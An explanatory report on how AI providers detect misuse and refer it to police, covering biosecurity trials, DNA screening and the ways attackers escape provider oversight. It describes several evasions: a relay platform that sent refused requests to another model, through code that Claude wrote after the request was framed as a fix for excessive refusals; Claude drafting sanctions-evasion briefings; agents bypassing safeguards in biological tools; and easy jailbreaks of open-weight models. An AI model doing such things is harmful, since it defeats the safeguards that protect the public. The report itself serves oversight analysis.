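OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes that judgement. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff review them along with the user's other activity. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company calls its criteria flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

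OpenAI published this account two months after the shooting but doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge in it or explain which criteria staff applied in June 2025. The company says some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. It has also acknowledged that its model's safety performance can get worse during long conversations, according to Gizmodo.

The requirement that a risk be imminent is hard to apply when people seek advice from a chatbot. When an agent is copying files from a victim's server, the harm is imminent, but someone who talks to a chatbot about violence may be months from acting, or may never act. A strict test of imminence would exclude many of the early warnings that chatbots are well placed to provide, while a loose one would send the police to many people who were never going to hurt anybody.

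An example with invented numbers shows how much the right threshold depends on the police. Suppose one attack is as bad as 1,000 needless police visits, and the police have a 50% chance of stopping an attack if OpenAI warns them. If *p* is the probability that a user will attack, a referral does more good than harm when:

0.5 × *p* × 1,000 > 1 − *p*

This is true whenever *p* is above about 0.2%, so OpenAI should refer people even if only about one in 500 of them would go on to attack. But if it did, the police might have too many tips to investigate any of them properly. If their chance of stopping an attack fell to 1%, the threshold would rise to about 9%. A provider that considers only the attacks it might fail to report could therefore send so many warnings that the police miss the attacks.

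Deciding what to report is also much easier when the content itself is the offence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child exploitation reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for them, in the first half of 2026. Software can compare a file with a database of known abusive images, but it can't do the same with a threat, because the same sentence could come from a novelist, an angry teenager or a killer.

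### An arrest in Brazil

OpenAI alerted the FBI to a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who, police believe, was planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack other people. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC report in Ukrainian, describes nearly two months of messages between him and ChatGPT. The FBI told the Brazilian authorities, and a cybercrime unit in the justice ministry passed the information to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June. They had prioritised the case because early information suggested he meant to kill the boy by 20 June.

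If the police are right, the warning arrived just in time. It could easily have come too late, because it had to pass through three government bodies before anyone could reach the farmer. The alleged deadline also made the danger look imminent, which a general wish to hurt people would not have done.

The head of the state's cybercrime police said that everything OpenAI reported had proved true when officers arrived. They found four bottles of unidentified substances, among other things. But the farmer denies intending to harm his son, and his lawyer argues that he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. After he had spent 54 days in custody, a court released him with an electronic tag and banned him from contact with the boy. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation. In September, the police were still investigating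 and he had not been charged.

The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). If so, investigators may have lacked evidence that could help either side. For example, a reply might show that the farmer was answering a hypothetical question, or that he persisted after the chatbot urged him to get help.

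It is hard to know whether a referral like this one has prevented a killing. When the police intervene and nobody dies, the suspect may have been dangerous or may never have intended to kill anyone. Physical evidence and charges can help distinguish the two, but many cases will probably produce neither.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company announced the figure on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, it did not say:

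- which countries or agencies received them
- how many concerned a threat to a specific person
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compared with earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations it had monitored.

OpenAI supported its claim of success with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. But Brazilian police arrested the farmer in June, so his case can't be among the third-quarter referrals.

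Even a full breakdown of the referrals would leave out the people OpenAI should have referred and didn't. Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, nothing in the figures would have distinguished the attacker from other banned users. After each serious attack, OpenAI could check whether the attacker had an account, whether its systems had flagged it and what its reviewers decided. If it published the results, outsiders could begin to estimate how many warnings it misses.

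The company has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company says it will include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the number of chats it ends automatically.

### Responses short of calling the police

OpenAI's October announcement also included measures for people whose conversations don't justify a call to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused. It will be able to end a chat if a user keeps returning to seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also give all users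 less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking.

These measures do less harm when OpenAI misjudges a user, so it can use them on weaker evidence. A novelist who loses a chat is harmed far less than a man who spends 54 days in custody. But a user who is serious about violence also loses only a chat, and OpenAI learns nothing more from a conversation it has ended.

Family members can sometimes help in ways OpenAI can't, such as by talking to a child, finding a doctor or locking up a gun. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who link their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. It also said in April that adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact, whom it could notify when they might need support. But telling a relative isn't always safe. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother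 and brother first, and the Brazilian suspect was the boy's father.

### Privacy and liability

OpenAI's systems have to examine the conversations of many harmless users to find the few dangerous ones, and its staff read some of those conversations. People use ChatGPT to write violent fiction, discuss the news and describe anger they don't intend to act on. Some will keep quiet if they think a stranger may pass their words to the police. That is a loss for honest users, and people who are considering violence may also give fewer warnings.

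The authorities also ask OpenAI for information, separately from the referrals it makes on its own initiative. OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the second half of 2025. The 794 included 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. In the 2025 period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. These requests show that OpenAI's records can help the police even when its monitors have noticed nothing.

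The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could affect how closely providers review users' chats. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI knew about the danger because its staff had reviewed the attacker's chats. If OpenAI had never reviewed them, the plaintiffs would have much less evidence of what it knew. If courts hold companies liable only for warnings they find and fail to pass on, a company could reduce its legal risk by finding fewer warnings, perhaps by keeping fewer records.

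Liability could also push a company to report every alarming conversation and leave the police to sort them out, much as banks file unnecessary reports about suspicious payments. A court could discourage wilful blindness by holding companies responsible for failing to look, but it would then have to decide how much of people's private conversation a company should read. OpenAI promised more intervention in its October announcement, and so far it hasn't responded to the lawsuits by looking away.

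### Buying goods for the Russian military

An agent can do more of the work when a harm depends on obtaining equipment. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a user in Russia, GTG-27006, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user was looking for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The goods included German-made instruments that measure magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews.

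Claude found middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European products, and drafted emails that hid who the real customers were. Browser agents collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender. The system also combined the spreadsheets and updated the user's procurement software, work that would have taken a clerk a long time.

Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". Companies ask for quotes and compare suppliers every day. The user's purpose was much clearer from briefings that Claude wrote for the user's director. In them, Claude acknowledged that European controls blocked a direct sale and explained how to send the goods through what it called a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

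Anthropic could therefore see both the story meant for the suppliers and the real plan, which gave it an advantage over the companies and officials who normally enforce export controls. A supplier would have seen only an email from somebody who claimed to work for a research organisation, and a customs officer would have seen only the shipping documents.

But the advantage came mostly from the briefings Claude wrote. If the user had written them without AI, the browser agents' logs might have shown little more than someone shopping for industrial parts. Anthropic would still have had its best evidence if a human clerk had done the shopping and Claude had written only the briefings. The case supports reading everything a user does with a model more than it supports concentrating on what the model's agents do.

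The harmful act also took place outside Anthropic's servers. The goods had to travel to Russia, and the user had Claude draft a message changing the recipient of an order that had supposedly already shipped. Anthropic banned the account, but a ban doesn't stop a shipment. A supplier can cancel an order, or a customs officer can seize it, if someone tells them which one to look for. They may have days or weeks to act, far longer than anyone has to stop an agent making a bank transfer.

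### Weapons that work without the provider

People who develop weapons with AI can reveal even more of their work to the provider. Governments, United Nations panels and other investigators usually had to reconstruct a weapons programme from public sources and recovered hardware. A provider may discover a programme while engineers are still writing the software.

A small team in Russia, which Anthropic calls GTG-27005, used Claude Code to develop a swarm of drones that would fly into their targets and explode. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to tell enemy forces from friendly ones, and repeatedly used a location in the Donetsk region as its example target. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. All this appeared in the team's sessions with Claude, so Anthropic had evidence of the drones' purpose as well as the code.

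The team designed the drones to carry their own small language model, which could select a target, including a person, and order the explosion without human approval. Once the drones were finished, an AI agent would have carried out the killing, and Anthropic would have seen none of its decisions because none would have passed through a provider. The claim that agents are easier to police doesn't apply to an agent that runs entirely on the attacker's hardware.

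Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team had been used only for normal freelance jobs. A monitor could have classified every session on those eight accounts correctly without finding any sign of the drones.

Rocket developers in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Anthropic learned about a failed rocket test when the developers asked Claude to explain it.

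Sometimes the work a user requests contradicts who they claim to be. A user in China who claimed to represent a manufacturer in the US defence sector used Claude to help write a Chinese-language proposal of more than 200 pages for a torpedo defence system. Anthropic concluded that the user was probably associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer seeking approval from the navy. The contradiction appeared even though Claude was mostly producing documents.

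Another user in China, GTG-17002, built a set of about 16 programs for planning attacks on air defences. The programs calculated how well an opponent's radars covered an area, assigned aircraft to jam them and ranked which targets to suppress first. At first, the software could have passed for a general military simulation. Partway through the project, the user revealed a likely opponent by changing the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker.

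Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to this user. But the user had also been running another model on an internal network and had already connected the targeting software to it.

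## How much of a biological threat passes through the provider's systems?

Only some of the work behind a biological attack can pass through an AI provider's systems, mainly the planning and the computer work. People still have to obtain materials, handle them in a laboratory and release the biological agent. The provider usually learns about those steps only if somebody describes them to a model.

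### From idea to release

The table divides the path into five stages and shows who might notice something wrong at each.

| Stage | What an agent can do | What people still do | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Discuss and summarise published research | Decide to cause harm | AI provider, friends, colleagues |
| Design | Much of the computer work | Check the plan | AI provider, companies that host biological software |
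| Obtaining materials | Find suppliers and fill in orders | Pass identity checks and take delivery | Suppliers, banks, customs officers |
| Laboratory work | Give advice and run some robots | Most of the handling | Colleagues, safety officers, the laboratory's owner |
| Release | Give advice | The act itself | Police and health authorities, perhaps only afterwards |

The harmful act is the release, which a person carries out. The claim's first premise, that the harmful act passes through the provider's systems, is therefore false here whether the person uses an agent or a chatbot. At most, the provider can see more of the preparation if the person uses an agent.

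Agents can already do a lot of that preparation. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that AI companies use to assess agents' biological abilities, leading models matched or beat human experts on tasks that combine biology with software. One model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully with a person assisting. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, adds that the experts had PhDs in biology and that the models' results were more mixed on tasks needing creativity. SecureBio concludes that AI is making some technical steps more accessible but does not yet automate the whole process.

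Planning a complete experiment is harder. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of laboratory planning, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable protocol only 27% of the time. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it solved 36 of the tasks. It usually had the basic knowledge but left out checks that an experienced biologist would make routinely. Someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one should therefore get much more out of such a model than a beginner.

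### A relay platform for virologists

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company believes it is the first private firm to publish evidence of this kind about its own platform. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could endanger them.

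The most detailed case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus that infects people. Gain-of-function research changes an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. It can contribute to vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, although the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

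The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to AI models. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, so the platform sent their requests through computers in the United States. It also used a service with zero data retention to hide what they wrote.

The platform's developers hid their own work less well. They used Claude to help build the platform, through fake accounts and through resellers, who sell access to a provider's model without its permission. These accounts did not have zero data retention, and in them the developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the platform from these accounts. If so, it saw more of what the engineers who built the relay were doing than of what the scientists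 who used it were doing.

It could not see into the laboratories and knew about the experiments only from the grant application and later research documents. A funding agency also follows a project through its paperwork, but can send an inspector as well.

In May, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and other affected AI companies what it had found. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through companies that had zero data retention.

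The developers also reduced the number of sensitive requests that reached Claude. They had already arranged to send the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and they then added a test that failed if any such request went to Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

Blocking denied the scientists Claude's help with their most sensitive work, but it also gave the platform a reason to move that work where Anthropic couldn't see it. Meanwhile, the virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups, which described the work in less alarming terms. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

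### What the classifiers let through

The classifiers treated the other four cases quite differently.

| Research | What Anthropic saw | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu in mammals | Weeks of study planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| A family of viruses that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
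| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new molecules, mainly for medicine | Allowed most of it by design |
| Redesigned toxins | Computer modelling and progress reports for a national programme | Allowed most of it by design |

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of research. Both models are in Anthropic's weakest class, and the company estimates that they provided mostly clerical help. This was a better outcome for the provider than the relay platform case, because the researcher got less help but Anthropic could still see the messages. It depended on the researcher accepting a weaker Claude model instead of going to a competitor.

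The grant application on the smallpox family of viruses came through another relay, a single account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, these customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had Opus 5 draft the entire application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. A monitor that summarised the account's activity would have mixed this customer's research with the other customers' work.

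The proposal's stated purpose was to find out how the virus escapes the immune system and to weaken the virus by removing that ability. Someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the ability could use the same findings. The classifiers had no rule against the stated purpose, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that the purpose was false.

The classifiers worked as intended in the venom and toxin cases. Anthropic built them to keep beginners from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. A stricter classifier might have stopped them, but it would also have stopped people researching painkillers.

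Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases because the researchers were using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. It had no clear rule to enforce against the biology itself, so a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept the account.

The researcher who redesigned toxins also told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in quarterly progress reports. Claude had worked on the projects those reports described, so the provider could read details the official reports were meant to conceal. Anthropic argues that such disclosures could give governments early warning of research they would otherwise miss.

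### Why intent is hard to read

A person who announces a plan to make a weapon is easy to block and report, but Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that the person isn't very sophisticated. A more careful user would describe a medical project, and the description might be accurate but incomplete.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought their research was basic or defensive, because their superiors hadn't told them the overall aim. Even a monitor that could read those researchers' minds would not have detected that they were working on weapons.

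Looking at an institution's wider activity helps, but it also includes many innocent people. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. If the company had banned everyone connected with these institutions, most of the projects it stopped would have been harmless.

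Anthropic concludes that access to the most capable biological help should depend on who the user is and where they work, as well as on what they ask. It wants trusted-access programmes, like the one it runs for security testers, and some data retention. This makes sense for the venom research, where a classifier could assess only the science. A hospital working on painkillers and a secret weapons laboratory can send the same request, and only information from outside the conversation could distinguish them.

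Checking institutions should work better against a lone impostor than against a state weapons programme, which can supply real scientists with real employers, as the Soviet Union did. The checks could also shut out honest researchers at small or unfamiliar institutions. Outsiders can't test how well the checks would have worked in these five cases because Anthropic withheld the names.

### How far does advice carry a beginner?

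All five cases involved working scientists. Someone with no laboratory experience would need much more help, and so might leave a longer record with the provider.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this question. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 people had only the internet.

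The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
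| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so the models may have helped people get started without helping many of them finish.

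A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The participants also didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, and the models were from mid-2025.

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 for someone who attended all 39 sessions. 60% of them also uploaded images for the models to analyse. A provider would therefore have had a long record of their work, even though they did all of it by hand. Most of that record, however, would have looked like a biology student's.

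But these people could have carried on without the model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks with AI tools blocked, so an AI provider would have had little or no record of them.

Researchers disagree about what held the beginners back. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggest another, that many beginners made unworkable choices at the start of the task. They reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with choices that people could make on a computer. Of the 60 participants who requested materials,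 only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

Bad advice may therefore have stopped many people before their manual skills mattered. But the 29 may have been more capable than the other participants, who might not have reached 41% even with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

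*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. It estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing undocumented failures takes years of experience. It also argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak base their estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The trial suggests that beginners struggle to combine basic skills into a longer procedure, although wrong advice accounts for some of their difficulty.

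AI helps beginners more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They may also need to ask fewer questions, so as models make fewer mistakes, a provider's most dangerous users could leave some of its shortest records.

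### Agents that run biological software

Biologists use specialised software, some of it based on AI, to analyse data and design molecules. An AI provider doesn't see this work when scientists run the software themselves, but if its agent runs the software, the provider receives the agent's commands and at least some of the results.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, explains that signs of misuse could appear in an agent's tool calls, the code it runs, the data it opens and how it combines many steps. The Forum therefore recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots. Developers can watch how their own agents use biological software, even though they can't watch everyone who uses it.

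A chatbot user might ask what a certain type of design program does, but so might any student. An agent asked to run the program needs data and a goal, and these could show the provider which organism the user is interested in and what they hope to change about it. The provider would have this evidence before anybody entered a laboratory.

When an agent runs design programs, the provider can see more of the design work, but its purpose isn't much clearer. Much of the programs' output isn't ordinary language, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may struggle to find suitable data for building classifiers that judge tool use. A vaccine project might also use the same programs in the same order as a weapons project.

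The new visibility comes with a new danger, because agents can supply some of the expertise in biology and computing that biological software often requires. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can already manage their first interactions with such tools, which could reduce the expertise users need. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that agents might help experts design things that neither the experts nor the software could have produced before.

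More harm could therefore get through even if the provider stopped much of it. In an invented example, 100 people attempt a harmful design by hand and five succeed, all unseen by the provider. If agents enabled 20 to succeed and the provider stopped half of those, ten would remain, twice as many as before.

Safeguards inside the biological software may not stop the threats a provider misses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum recommends combining protections in the model, the harness, the software and the systems that run them. Someone using an open-weight model could avoid the provider's protections entirely.

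Agents might eventually make some laboratory work visible too. Cloud laboratories run experiments from instructions that customers send over the internet. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents using them could further reduce the skill and effort biological research requires. But the laboratory's operator would receive the instructions and could refuse them, which nobody can do when a person works alone in a private room. The AI provider might also see the instructions if its agent wrote them.

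### Screening DNA orders

Many projects need synthetic DNA before laboratory work can begin, whoever does the design. Companies make this DNA to order and can check both the requested sequence and the customer. A supplier that recognises a dangerous sequence can refuse the order, whether a person or an agent placed it.

The United States has made these checks stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

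It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A newly purchased machine must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This adds a check on DNA synthesis that neither an AI provider nor a DNA company could otherwise see.

Researchers who violate the policy can lose their federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and the people most likely to buy DNA for an attack may be among them. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the checks to every supplier and has urged it to combine two pending bills.

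*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes biosecurity experts who welcome the new US rules on synthetic DNA but see limits. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects them to make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that they apply only in the United States, leave out machines already in use and don't cover every way of obtaining dangerous material. She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards agency NIST, which has to test the screening systems, will have enough money.

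*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. That could spread screening faster than a treaty would.

Even the targets that advocates have set would leave gaps. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). Buyers could avoid screening entirely if they knew which suppliers didn't screen, so Monrad and colleagues also want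 to keep that information from attackers.

Screening might have done little about the scientists in Anthropic's five cases. They worked outside the countries Anthropic serves, and at least some had the backing of state institutions, so an American funding rule may not have applied to them. A supplier that checked its customers could also have found a real researcher at a real institute with a plausible reason for the order. The supplier would then have had to make the same judgement about dual use as the AI provider, although it would have known what the researcher planned to take into the laboratory.

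## How does AI use escape the provider's view, and can the view be restored?

An AI provider can police only the work that passes through its systems, and it can keep people out only if it recognises them when they return. AI use can escape these controls in four main ways: through privately run open-weight models, stolen credentials, access bought from a reseller, and services with zero data retention.

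The ways of escaping the provider's view differ in what they hide. Stolen credentials and resellers hide who the user is, but the provider still receives their requests. Zero data retention lets the provider check activity as it happens but leaves almost no records to investigate later. A privately run open-weight model hides everything from AI providers.

### Stolen keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Companies sometimes accidentally leave working keys in software they publish. The hacktivist wrote a program that collected these keys and spread the campaign's requests across them, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

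The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole about 140,000 records from one of them, a platform for managing political campaigns. The records included users' political opinions. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other breaches and put a search service on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

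Anthropic still received the agents' commands, so a monitor that judged what the agents were doing had as much evidence as in any other intrusion. But a stolen key makes it harder to decide how to respond to an alarm, because blocking the key may shut down an innocent customer's products, and the attacker may have many other keys. Requiring customers to replace their keys every week, as Anthropic's verified security testers must, would also be less effective against someone who keeps finding new ones.

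Stolen keys probably hide requests for advice better than they hide agents, because an agent that works for hours runs up a bill the key's owner might notice, while a few questions cost almost nothing.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, got its keys from a company that builds on AI. The group had already broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. It then planted malicious instructions in a system the company used for automated testing, which gave the group the company's keys for several AI providers. The group switched to those keys automatically and kept attacking the company and other targets at the company's expense.

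Anthropic says that all of these keys came from customers' systems and that the group never got into Anthropic's systems. A provider's knowledge of its users therefore depends partly on how carefully thousands of customers guard their keys.

### Resold access

Many stolen keys end up with resellers, who replace them as they reach their limits. A reseller's customers may share an account, so if a monitor flags one request, the provider may not know which other requests came from the same person. Banning the account stops everyone who uses it, but only until the reseller supplies another.

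Some resellers cheat their customers. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic therefore saw none of the work these customers thought they were doing with Claude, and the stolen accounts hid the identities of the strangers who used them.

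A reseller hides the user's identity from the provider. If an agent carries out an attack, the provider can still use its logs to warn the victims. But when someone only asks for advice, their identity is often the most useful thing the provider could give the police.

### Missing records

When investigators discover a campaign, they usually search old logs for the same person's earlier work, other accounts and other victims. Under zero data retention, those logs don't exist. The relay platform for virologists used zero data retention for this reason.

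Zero data retention hides more from the provider when someone asks for occasional advice than when an agent works on one long task. The agent's harness usually resends the task's earlier steps, but questions asked weeks apart each arrive without the others.

An agent's user can start new sessions to break up the provider's record, but the agent then needs a way to remember what it was doing. GTG-10007, the group with the exploit foundry, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. An agent has to read such notes to use them, so at least some of them pass through the provider again.

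### Open-weight models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse this training easily. A hosting company could still monitor people who use an open-weight model through its service, but people who run the model on their own machines have no provider to monitor them.

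The models' built-in safeguards have performed poorly in tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but government testers have had similar results. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by retrying a few times.

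Advice escapes the provider's view in the same way. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Some attackers use AI in ways that are hard for providers to monitor. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground marketplaces were selling custom models and models with their safeguards broken. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining security-testing software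 with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The difference between the two matters because a provider still receives an attacker's requests when they come through a reseller. The quoted warning doesn't separate them, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise providers can't see. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If they do, Anthropic's reports understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

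### How far behind are open-weight agents?

If open-weight agents were much worse than hosted ones, serious attackers would have to return to a provider. Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best hosted models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks the models can handle. AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured cybersecurity skills.

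| Measure | Source | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---:|
| General ability | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Length of task | Mozilla | Open models in general | 4.4 |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| Overall cybersecurity ability | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

These figures aren't fully comparable, because the gap grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. AISI measured the gap from release to release, while Barry's figure is the gap some time after GLM-5.3 came out.

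The gap has narrowed over a longer period. AISI had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind on cybersecurity through most of 2025. Mozilla estimates that open models double the length of task they can handle every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but either rate could change.

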